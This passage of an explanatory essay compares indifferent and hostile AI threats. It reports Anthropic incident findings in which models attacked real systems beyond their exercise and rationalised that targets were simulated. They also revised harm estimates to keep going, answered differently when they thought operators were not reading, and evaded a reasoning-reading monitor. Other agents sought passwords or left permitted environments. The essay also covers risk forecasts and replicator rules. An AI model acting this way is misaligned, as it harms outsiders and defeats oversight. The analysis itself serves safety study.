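Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond its assigned exercise or tried to hide what it was doing. It did find recklessness, meaning that the models kept trying to finish the task even when this could hurt someone. It also found biased reasoning, in which they interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

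These are poor conditions for detecting hostility, because the models were instructed to attack something. A model that attacks the wrong target may be careless or indifferent to the harm, but someone else told it to attack. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to give up, but a fault in the test stopped it from ending the task. It tried to quit seven more times during the run.

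The internal research model also stopped when it had an easy way to do so. Anthropic replayed its run with an added command for ending a broken task without penalty, and in every replay the model used the command within four turns of losing its target. An AI that valued the flag above everything else would have had less reason to stop while it still had some chance of finding it. The harm in these two cases therefore came partly from a test that lacked a proper way to end a broken task.

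Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. Such incidents are therefore rare among all runs. But in most runs the model has no impossible task, order to attack or open connection, so the search can't show how often a model would behave this way if it had all three.

The account also comes from Anthropic itself, which has engaged METR to investigate the four incidents independently. METR's November 2026 report on AI research at Anthropic is separate from that investigation, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out.

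### Whether models stop when the harm is real

A model that refuses a harmful request shows some sign of concern, though it may only be following a rule. In the self-replication tests by Air and colleagues, GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in about one in ten. A more informative test is whether a model abandons a task after learning that someone will be hurt.

Let B be the value that a system places on finishing its task. Let p be the probability that the victims are real, H the harm to them if they are, and w the weight that the system gives to that harm. It stops if

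w × p × H > B

An indifferent system gives no weight to harm to people (w = 0), so the risk of harming them never makes it stop, even if it is certain that the victims are real. A system that cares strongly about people stops while the probability that the victims are real (p) is still low, because even a small chance of serious harm matters more to it than winning an exercise.

Anthropic came close to varying p by restarting its models from chosen points in the records, with small changes to the text. Claude Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69 percent of the unmodified replays. Adding a registration record for a business that was years old made almost no difference (67 percent). A notice that access was not permitted cut the figure to about 23 percent, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read data. A direct note from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 therefore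 responded to whether it had permission and hardly at all to evidence that the victims were real, which looks more like obedience than concern.

Claude Mythos 5 is harder to classify. Anthropic replayed the episode, adding signs that the system was real just before the point where the model had committed itself to publishing the malicious software. The model then wrote that the target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, but it went ahead about as often as before. It stopped publishing the software by the original route only when told bluntly that the machine was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22 percent of replays.

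That pattern fits a small but positive w, since the model stopped when p was close to 1. It also fits w = 0 combined with obedience, since an obedient model would also stop at a real machine that was obviously outside the exercise. The replays cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The internal research model provided the most encouraging case at first, because it stopped without a prompt. In July, Anthropic suggested that more advanced models might be responding better. But when researchers replayed the moment at which it had stopped, it did so within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of the replays. If each later stretch of ten actions carried the same independent chance, the probability of stopping within n stretches would be

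1 − 0.945^n

The cumulative chance of stopping reaches about one half after 120 actions (12 stretches) and 94 percent after 500. But if some replays would never stop, waiting longer would not help in those cases. Anthropic does not know which possibility is closer to the truth. Either way, 120 actions can do a lot of damage to a network.

Instructions also lost their effect quickly. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to stay within its task just before a harmful action, the model stopped in 90 percent of replays. When it had taken three turns since the reminder, it stopped in only 40 percent. A single reminder is therefore weak protection in a run of nearly 2,000 actions.

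Newer models did better in simulated versions of the exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. In a separate test of whether models would try to leave their permitted environment, the figures were 59 percent for Mythos 5, 15 percent for Opus 5 and 0 percent for Mythos 5.1. But in a replay of the internal research model's run, starting at the point where that model began attacking its neighbours, Opus 5 almost never held back.

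The two newer models took severely harmful actions only in runs where they wrote that their surroundings were simulated, and in these tests they were right. A model that cares about people could reasonably behave this way, because breaking into a simulated company hurts no one. The danger is that a model may mistake real surroundings for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic suspects that training encourages this mistake, since many training tasks are simulations.

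Training can also reduce the problem. Anthropic has built tasks that are impossible to complete properly and rewards a model for accepting failure on them. In one experiment, a version of Mythos 5 that was trained on more tasks designed to teach limits reasoned with less bias than the released version. Anthropic had removed some early tasks of this kind from the released model's training, partly because it feared they made the model lazy, and employees found the model more usable without them. It now calls the removal a mistake. Training therefore seems able to make models more cautious, but developers have a commercial reason not to do so.

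### Why stated reasoning is weak evidence of motive

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This text may not accurately show what the model believes and wants. Anthropic relied on it in its first account of why Claude had attacked real systems, concluding that Claude believed they were simulated. In September the company withdrew that claim, saying it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from what the model said.

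Mythos 5 gave good reasons for the change. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident by itself, and the copies judged that 79 percent of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in about 1 percent of its actions. Since it was able to recognise the evidence, the course of action it had already chosen probably had a considerable influence on the belief it wrote down.

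Its answers also depended on who seemed to be reading them. It admitted possible harm in 13 percent of answers to ordinary questions, but in 27 percent when the question came as a private note that the operators would not read. In one exchange it estimated a 5 percent chance that its target was real. When the researchers asked why it was continuing despite a 5 percent chance of harm, it lowered the estimate to 1 or 2 percent, or less, without any new evidence.

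The internal research model was no more consistent. When asked whether it would proceed if it knew for certain that a target was real, it answered no in 225 of 300 responses. In 210 of those 225, it then continued its task, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it would do.

The written reasoning still affects the model's later actions, even if it is a poor guide to what produced it. When Anthropic inserted a statement into the internal model's reasoning that the company was real, the model stopped every time. It never stopped when the inserted statement was that everything was simulated. The reasoning can also mislead readers. An AI monitor flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, but about 50 percent when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions.

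Some stated reasoning deserves more trust. The Hugging Face agents wrote openly that they were cheating and that the attack was outside their task, which a system making up excuses would have little reason to write. But admitting an act does not establish the motive for it, and METR relied on another AI system to sort the motives.

Examining the model's internal activity has not yet settled the question either. Anthropic used a tool that translates this activity into short English explanations. In 234 actions, Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, and for 44 of them the tool produced an explanation suggesting that the model registered the surroundings as real. Because such tools can produce false explanations, Anthropic considers this only weak evidence that the model doubted what it wrote. Its researchers also disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something.

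Experiments that change one fact and observe what the model does avoid some of these problems, because they do not depend on the model's explanation of itself. But a replay starts in the middle of a run, so the model may keep misbehaving partly because the record is already full of misbehaviour.

### How far the findings carry over to a superintelligence

The incidents support part of the theory of indifferent AI. Systems with narrow, harmless-sounding goals harmed outsiders because they expected this to help them reach those goals. Of the 100 Hugging Face agents, 66 wanted infrastructure or passwords for general use, which is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts. There was less evidence of self-preservation. Some agents ended their own runs for the benefit of the group, and the early version of Opus 4.6 kept trying to quit.

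The theory also assumes a stable final goal, which present models may not have. Their behaviour changed in response to a notice on a web page, a recent reminder or the wording of a question. This makes it less likely that they are following a long-term plan against people, but their good behaviour is just as changeable. If more capable systems pursue their aims more consistently, the result could be better or much worse, depending on the aims.

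Greater ability would fix failures caused by confusion, since a superintelligence should be far better at telling a real hospital from a simulated one, but it would make failures caused by lack of concern more dangerous. Mythos 5's behavior could fit either explanation, but Opus 4.7 knew that it was attacking a real company, and many of the Hugging Face agents knew that the attack was outside their task. Greater ability might also make a system better at inventing excuses, since the two models that argued hardest that the internet was fake were among Anthropic's most capable.

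Having many copies of one model offers little protection, because they share its faults and cannot act as independent checks. Over 90 percent of the agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the Hugging Face attack quickly joined in. Among hundreds of people in the same position, several would probably have raised the alarm.

Good behaviour in tests becomes weaker evidence as models get better at recognising tests. Even with present models, Anthropic's tests before release did not predict the 2026 incidents. A test also cannot give a model the options that a superintelligence would have. The case for fearing indifference is mainly about an AI that people are unable to switch off, and no one has observed how any AI behaves in that situation.

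## Probability estimates and what they rest on

In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University held a conference on dangers that could kill much of humanity. In an informal questionnaire, participants gave their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) gives the median answers for weapons, accidents and superintelligence, which can be compared directly.

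| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Worst nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Any cause | | | 19% |

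By these medians, a nanotechnology weapon was ten times as likely to wipe out humanity as a nanotechnology accident. The median for superintelligent AI was 5 percent both for a billion deaths and for extinction, which suggests that participants expected an AI that killed a billion people to kill the rest too.

Participants put the chance of extinction at 4 percent from all wars combined, but 5 percent from nanotechnology weapons alone. These estimates are consistent only if some of the danger from those weapons comes from outside war, such as from terrorism.

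Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution. They did not state how many people answered, and they excluded blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. The participants had also chosen to attend a conference on catastrophe, where, according to Reason's dispatch *The End of Humanity*, a series of talks described how billions of people might die. Vivid examples can make an event seem more likely, so the participants' opinions were unlikely to be typical.

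### How nanotechnology dropped out of the forecasts

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology at the top of its list of sudden ways in which humanity could end. By 2015 the order had changed. The Global Challenges Foundation's *12 Risks with infinite impact* estimated a 0.01 percent chance that, within a century, nanotechnology would end human life or cause a collapse from which civilisation would not recover. Its estimate for AI was 0 to 10 percent.

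The 2015 figure for nanotechnology is one five-hundredth of the 2008 median for nanotechnology weapons. No discovery in those seven years had shown the weapons to be that much less dangerous. Different groups made the two estimates by different methods, and neither group had much evidence.

The large forecasting exercises of the 2020s have no separate question on nanotechnology, which appears mainly as something an AI might use. Its disappearance as a separate topic reflects slow laboratory progress on nanotechnology and much faster progress in AI. As a result, there is no current forecast for self-replicating weapons other than pathogens.

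### What the later figures cover

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe, which he defined as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimated the chance that AI systems would cause such a catastrophe by seeking power that nobody meant them to have.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 89 experts, about 30 of whom specialised in AI. The other 80 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, mostly about politics and economics. Rose Hadshar and the institute later published a summary of the forecasts on AI.

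*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The most recent large set of figures is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which gives estimates from a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public in May and June 2026.

| Source | Date of estimate | Event | Probability |
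| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ord | 2020 | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2120 | 10% |
| Carlsmith | April 2021 | Power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070 | 5% (over 10% since May 2022) |
| Tournament superforecasters | October 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% |
| Tournament AI experts | October 2022 | The same | 12% |
| Tournament superforecasters | October 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 | 0.38% |
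| Tournament AI experts | October 2022 | The same | 3% |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no deadline | 5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel of experts | May–June 2026 | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

All the group figures are medians. The percentages are not directly comparable because the events they refer to differ so much. For example, Ord and Carlsmith could count it as a catastrophe if an AI took permanent control but left eight billion people alive, but this would not count under the tournament's definitions.

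None of these figures separates a hostile AI from an indifferent one. Carlsmith's estimate comes closest to isolating the danger from an AI's own aims, because it excludes cases where people use AI to harm others.

The superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 4 percent for nuclear weapons and 2.13 percent for AI. But they thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction (0.38 percent against 0.074 percent). The low extinction figure for nuclear weapons fits RAND's conclusion that some people would probably survive a full nuclear war. When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce such risks, the superforecasters gave AI the largest share, despite their low estimates.

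The 2026 panel's figures are conditional on the pace of AI progress, so they do not give an overall probability. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. The experts judged the risk by 2100 to be five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one. They also gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Such an event is much easier to forecast than extinction, because smaller accidents and cyberattacks already happen.

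### Multiplying the steps of an argument

Carlsmith divided his argument into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones had happened. The table compares his numbers with those of two imaginary readers who give different probabilities for the first five steps but the same one for the last.

| Step, by 2070 | More sceptical reader | Carlsmith | More worried reader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
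| People can afford to build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 55% | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| A version that would seek power is much easier to build than a safe one, and still looks attractive to use | 30% | 40% | 55% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 55% | 65% | 80% |
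| This grows until nearly all people have permanently lost power | 30% | 40% | 60% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All six | 1.8% | 5.1% | 18% |

The sceptical reader's estimates for the first five steps are each 10 percentage points below Carlsmith's, and the worried reader's are 10 to 20 points above his. No evidence now available could show that any of these estimates is unreasonable, yet the final results differ tenfold. Carlsmith's own result also varied, from about 1 to about 40 percent, when he used low and high values for each step, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending partly on his mood.

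The number of steps can also bias the result. People hesitate to call anything 95 percent likely, so adding steps tends to lower the final estimate. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides much the same argument differently, with a separate step for whether an AI knows that it is an AI and whether it is still in training. Carlsmith tried a version with only three steps and again got about 5 percent, but he had adjusted his answers to be consistent, so this was not an independent check.

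Another common mistake is to forget that the earlier steps have already happened. Suppose that safety is either easy or hard, with equal probability, and that an argument has five steps. Each step has a 20 percent chance if safety is easy and an 80 percent chance if it is hard. Averaged over both cases, each step has a 50 percent chance, and someone who multiplies these averages gets

0.5^5 ≈ 3%

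But the steps tend to succeed or fail together. The correct answer is

(0.2^5 + 0.8^5) / 2 ≈ 16%

If the first step happens, that is evidence that safety is hard, which makes the second step more likely. A forecaster who does not adjust for this will underestimate the risk. Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy.

Carlsmith's product also leaves out other routes to the same outcome, such as someone building a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. But his estimate could be too high because, as he admitted, detailed pictures of the future are usually wrong, and most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

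Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is a good way to find out where two people disagree, but it measures risk poorly because the result can be no more reliable than the guesses that go into it.

### What a survey of experts can support

Experts make good forecasts in fields where they regularly learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do the next day. AI researchers know a great deal about how to build AI, but they get no such feedback on their predictions about extinction.

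The wording of a question can change the answer a good deal. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the median answer was 5 percent. When they asked other researchers for the chance that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, the median was 10 percent. The second event is one way the first could happen, so it can't be more likely.

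The wording of questions had an even larger effect on estimates of timing. Researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but they didn't give the same chance that all human occupations could be automated until 2116. It is hard to see why the second should take 69 years longer.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the objection that framing a survey around extinction promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. It may, but a survey has to mention extinction to find out what researchers think about it. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* defended the method and promised the results of another survey, from 2024, "soon".

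The survey is evidence that serious concern about extinction is not confined to a few people outside the field, but it does not establish that the chance of extinction is 5 percent.

### Why experts and superforecasters stayed apart

The tournament's organisers hoped discussion would bring the forecasts closer together. Participants worked in teams and could win prizes for explaining their reasons well. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that after four months neither side had changed the other's views much.

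The Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group in April and May 2023, as *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes. To ensure a large disagreement, the institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. Over eight weeks, the worried group's median estimate for an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent.

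The disagreement probably didn't come from misunderstanding. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the worried group 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. They also largely agreed about whether powerful AI was coming, as both groups gave about a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would surpass people at over 95 percent of economically relevant mental work.

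They disagreed about what would follow. The sceptics thought that killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI, and that society would respond to warnings. They started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. The worried group also trusted long theoretical arguments more.

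Some of the gap reflected disagreement about timing. The worried group's median estimate for when AI would replace people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The worried group gave a 40 percent chance of a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30 percent.

A little arithmetic shows why arguments alone were unlikely to close the gap. Evidence changes a probability according to

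new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A chance of 0.12 percent means odds of about 1 to 832, and a chance of 20 percent means odds of 1 to 4. To move from the first to the second, a sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208, meaning that the evidence is about 208 times as probable if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. An argument that both sides have known for years can't be nearly that strong.

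The participants looked for questions whose answers, mostly due by 2030, would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Even that answer would be expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap. The 2026 copying tests address only the copying part of the question.

Karger and colleagues also suggest that people with strong views may look for evidence that supports them, especially when a forecast is so distant that they won't be embarrassed if it proves wrong. In the tournament, those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long range but not the short range, and they overestimated how worried other people were. The first finding could also arise without bias, since anyone who thinks the danger depends on much more capable AI would expect little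 danger in the near future.

The organisers had tried to replace the missing feedback with reciprocal scoring, which rewarded people for predicting other participants' forecasts. The superforecasters who did best at this put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088 percent, compared with 0.38 percent for superforecasters overall. But superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. They are a small community and often discuss their forecasts, so the method may partly have measured how well they knew each other.

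### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI.

| What AI achieved | Probability given by superforecasters | Probability given by experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
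| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

An earlier experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt had a similar result. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), progress on MATH and other tests between 2021 and 2023 was faster than AI experts and superforecasters had expected.

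Across all the questions that had answers, including those on energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, so the results don't show that the experts were also right about extinction. Both groups expected too much of some climate technologies, such as machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The more accurate forecasters did not hold systematically different views on extinction, as the correlations between accuracy and those views were all close to zero.

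By their own reasoning, the superforecasters should still raise their estimates somewhat if AI progresses rapidly. In a survey after the tournament, those who responded put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1 percent if AI that could fully replace human labour arrived by 2070, up from their earlier unconditional forecast of 0.225 percent. That is a more than fourfold increase, but still far below the worried group's 20 percent.

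The record also supports extrapolating trends. On the 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that continued the current trend, partly because many of the quantities changed slowly. A measured trend can therefore support a forecast for the next few years, such as Anthropic's projection for small models that copy themselves. Nobody has measured over time whether AIs care about people, so extrapolation can't predict whether an AI will.

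### What physics and history can support

Physical limits are the most reliable basis for a forecast, but they rarely produce a probability. They can rule out a plan or set a minimum time for it, without indicating whether anyone will try it. For example, Freitas's heat calculation limits how fast replicators could consume the biosphere without anyone noticing, and the mass of a billion drones makes them hard to deliver.

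Historical frequency works best for events that have happened many times. For one that has never happened, a common starting point is the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised. After n years without the event, the chance of it in the next year is

1 / (n + 2)

Both the United States and the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons by 1949, and there has been no nuclear war in the 77 years since. Laplace's rule of succession therefore gives a probability of 1/79, or about 1.3 percent, for a nuclear war in the next year. The rule assumes that the risk is the same every year, which is doubtful, but the estimate is at least based on a real record.

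No superintelligence has existed, so the rule has zero years of data and gives 1/2, which is just the assumption built into it. The calculation for many possible attackers has the same shortage of evidence. Bacteria and wars are partial comparisons, and people can reasonably disagree about which fits, as the two groups of forecasters did.

### The argument from the silent sky

Some people look to space for a longer record of what happens to civilisations. The galaxy has hundreds of billions of stars and is over ten billion years old, but astronomers have found no sign of any other civilisation. If technology usually destroys its makers, that would explain why. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom treats the lack of any sign as indirect evidence about the risk to humanity.

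In 1983 the astrophysicist David Brin reviewed possible explanations for what he called the "Great Silence". One was that deadly self-replicating probes destroy any civilisation that reveals itself by radio, which people now call the Berserker hypothesis, after Saberhagen's war machines. Brin found it alarmingly consistent with the facts. It requires only one civilisation to have launched such probes, whereas many other explanations require every civilisation to behave the same way. The probes would also have had plenty of time to spread, because the galaxy is about 100,000 light years across and probes travelling at 1 percent of the speed of light could cross it in 10 million years, less than a thousandth of its age.

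The fact that nothing has attacked us yet is weak evidence against hostile probes, because strong radio signals have been leaving the Earth for only about 90 years. A probe 50 light years away could have detected the first of them around 1986 and, travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, would then need 500 years to get here.

A civilisation's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because any civilisation that can look back at its history will find that it has survived. This would be true whether probes destroyed 1 percent of young civilisations in its galaxy or 99 percent.

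Some philosophers think humanity's survival is still evidence. In an example from John Leslie, a prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss, even though he could not have wondered about it if they had hit him. Philosophers disagree about how far this reasoning applies to a whole species.

Evidence that does not depend on our survival avoids this problem. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that if cosmic disasters often sterilised planets, most surviving observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, and they concluded that such disasters strike a planet less than about once in a billion years. This counts against probes that destroy every living world, but not against probes that wait for a radio signal. However, the Earth's air has contained oxygen, a sign of life visible from far away,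 for over two billion years. Anyone building a machine to prevent rivals would have had good reason to make it act on that sign instead of waiting for radio.

An indifferent superintelligence is a worse explanation of the silence. If AI systems usually killed their makers and then gathered resources, as instrumental convergence predicts, the AI systems would still exist. Some of them should have covered stars with solar collectors, whose waste heat astronomers could detect, or reached the Earth long ago. Expansion at nearly the speed of light would explain only why we see no such AI, since it might arrive with little warning and nobody would be left to observe it in the places it had already reached. The silence of other civilisations in the places it has not reached would remain unexplained.

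A replicator that consumed one planet and could not leave it would fit the silence from space better, as would a nuclear war or the absence of other civilizations. In 2018 Sandberg, Drexler and Ord showed that the silence seems surprising largely because people multiply single best guesses about how often life, intelligence and technology arise, when some of those guesses could be wrong by many powers of ten. When the three allowed for that uncertainty, they found a substantial chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe. If it is, the silence is no evidence that technology destroys civilizations.

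## What the difference means for safety work and rules

Nobody has a reliable probability for either threat, but governments and companies still have to choose defences, and a defence that works against one may do nothing against the other. If someone builds a weapon to kill people, defenders can deny them tools, look for signs of their plans or threaten them. The developers of an indifferent AI may be kind and law-abiding, so a search for bad intentions might find none.

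### Which defences fit which threat

Limits on access make an attacker's work harder. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders for parts of dangerous germs, and AI companies can train their models to refuse to help with weapons. In Sotos's calculation, such limits lower N, the number of people able to cause a catastrophe, while deterrence lowers p, the chance that any one of them does so. Early detection reduces the damage if both fail.

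An indifferent superintelligence would have no reason to fear retaliation if it expected to win. Threats would do little to deter its developers either, because they do not expect a disaster. Legal liability for accidents would encourage them to take care, but no company could pay damages for extinction. The defences that fit this threat are alignment research and limits on how capable an AI anyone may build, even with good intentions.

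The right defence against a hostile AI depends on how it became hostile. If its maker made it hostile on purpose, limits on access help. If the hostility came from a stray minus sign or careless fine-tuning, tests before release are more useful.

| Measure | Against a deliberate weapon | Against an indifferent superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Helps | Hardly helps, because the AI could use other methods |
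| Threats of retaliation | Help against most states, but not against people who want to die | Do not help once the AI expects to win |
| Training AI models to refuse dangerous requests | Helps, unless the attacker can retrain the model | Hardly helps |
| Alignment research | Hardly helps, because an attacker would choose a bad goal | Helps |
| Limits on how capable an AI anyone may build | Help if the attacker needs AI | Help |
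| Means of finding and removing copies | Help | Help until the AI can resist |

Some measures reduce one danger and increase the other. An AI that reliably did what its operator wanted would remove much of the danger from indifference, but a doomsday cult could use it as a reliable weapon. Publishing a model's weights lets independent researchers check it for bad goals, and also lets attackers remove its refusals. Secrecy keeps dangerous knowledge from attackers, but it hides a careless laboratory from the people who might stop it.

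Compliance may be easier to verify for AI than for biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and a plant that makes germs for weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines. Training a leading AI model takes a huge data centre that is visible to satellites and uses a great deal of electricity, and inspectors could count its chips. They would lose this advantage as training needed fewer chips.

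Both threats call for the ability to stop a replicator after it starts to spread. Let D be the number of copies when defenders notice it, C the number at which it is too late, and T the doubling time. The time they have left is

T × log₂(C / D)

Suppose defenders notice a software replicator at 1,000 copies and can no longer stop it once it reaches two million, the size of the Kimwolf botnet. That leaves about 11 doublings. They have nearly 13 days at 28 hours per doubling, Anthropic's fastest estimate for television boxes, but less than 14 hours at Mirai's 75 minutes per doubling. If they noticed it at 100 copies, they would gain nearly four more days against the slow replicator, but only about four hours against the fast one.

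Doubling T, by contrast, doubles all the time they have. Measures that slow copying therefore help more than better alarms when the replicator is fast. Britain's ban on shared factory passwords for consumer devices, in force since April 2024, would have blocked Mirai's main method of spreading, for example. None of this would help much against a superintelligence that waited until it had a way around the defences.

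### What the words "grey goo" did to nanotechnology

In the 1990s few people outside science fiction and Drexler's circle had heard of grey goo. Joy's 2000 essay and Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey* changed that. In the novel, according to University of Toronto Magazine, swarms of tiny flying robots infect people and make them melt. In January 2003 the ETC Group, a Canadian campaign group, called for a moratorium on producing new nanomaterials. That April, British newspapers reported that the Prince of Wales was worried about grey goo. In June the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology.

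The two academies published their report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, in July 2004. They had found no evidence that anyone would build self-replicating nanomachines in the foreseeable future, and they discussed them mainly in an annex. They were more concerned that loose nanoparticles and nanotubes might damage the lungs or the environment. They recommended that regulators treat these as new chemicals and that companies avoid releasing them until scientists knew more. That same month, the Prince wrote that he had never used the expression "grey goo" and that the idea belonged in science fiction.

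By June 2004, Drexler regretted the phrase "grey goo". He wrote that he had put the worst case into his 1986 book because he feared readers would be so taken with the benefits of nanotechnology that they would ignore the risks. He still thought it would have been irresponsible to leave the risks out, but he would have chosen a duller name, such as "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication", and described a desktop factory sooner. He thought the chief danger was how people would choose to use the technology while companies and states competed, and that grey goo had diverted attention from it.

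He also complained about how researchers in other fields reacted to the image. They had begun to call their own work nanotechnology, and in trying to separate it from grey goo they denied, wrongly in his view, that molecular manufacturing was possible. Smalley, for example, mixed the two questions in his last letter to Drexler. After his arguments about chemistry, he accused Drexler and the people around him of having "scared our children".

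Press reports also got the correction wrong. University of Toronto Magazine reported that Drexler had dismissed runaway replication as a myth, though he had not called it impossible. A newspaper that Drexler quotes reported him as saying that there was nothing to fear from nanotechnology and, two sentences later, that it might produce powerful weapons.

Still, the alarm over an imaginary machine may well have helped to get a real hazard examined. The academies' study followed within months and drew attention to nanoparticles, which companies were already making. The alarm did much less to draw attention to the weapons and strategic rivalry that worried Drexler most.

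Another advantage of his duller name is that "deliberately engineered" immediately makes readers ask who would do such a thing, which is the right first question about a weapon. "Grey goo" describes what the victims would see, but not whether anyone meant it to happen.

### Whether the malicious robot does the same to AI

The popular picture of dangerous AI is a robot that hates people, like Saberhagen's Berserkers. Someone with this picture in mind will look for hatred in present systems, find very little and wrongly conclude that there is no danger. They will also favor the wrong remedy, because banning evil robots will seem sufficient and a company that builds a helpful assistant will seem to be doing nothing risky.

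The same problem occurs with autonomous weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that these weapons are defined by what they do, although the phrase "killer robots" may suggest a robot soldier. After a person activates one, it can select and attack a target without further approval. Some do not use AI, and many military drones are not autonomous.

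Defenders of vivid language can answer that people ignore dull language. The international campaign for a treaty calls itself Stop Killer Robots, and it has spent more than a decade lobbying diplomats who use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems". Most governments now side with the campaign, though it's unclear how much the name helped. The survey experiments by Hoes and Gilardi are also evidence against the idea that frightening stories about AI reduce people's concern about its present harms.

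But a story can be vivid without being about malice. In 2015 the physicist Stephen Hawking compared people facing a superintelligence to ants living where a hydroelectric project will flood the land. The person in charge doesn't hate ants, but the ants will die anyway. This story is as easy to remember as one about a killer robot, and it helps people ask about the project and its goals. The malicious robot is a fair picture of a weapon that someone builds to kill, but it is a mistake to use it for every AI threat.

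### Rules that name replication

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that Drexler co-founded, drew up the earliest detailed rules. Its guidelines for molecular nanotechnology grew out of a workshop in 1999, and it revised them until 2006. The main rule is that an artificial replicator must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. A designer could ensure this by making the machine depend on a fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, or on instructions broadcast from outside.

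The guidelines also recommend encrypting any instructions that a replicator carries, so that a copying error scrambles all of them. In von Neumann's scheme, an error could remove a safety device but leave the machine able to reproduce. With encryption, nearly any error would make the offspring sterile.

The guidelines are voluntary. They are suited to preventing a replicator from escaping by accident, because engineers who want to avoid accidents have good reason to follow them. They would not prevent a deliberate attack, since an attacker would ignore them.

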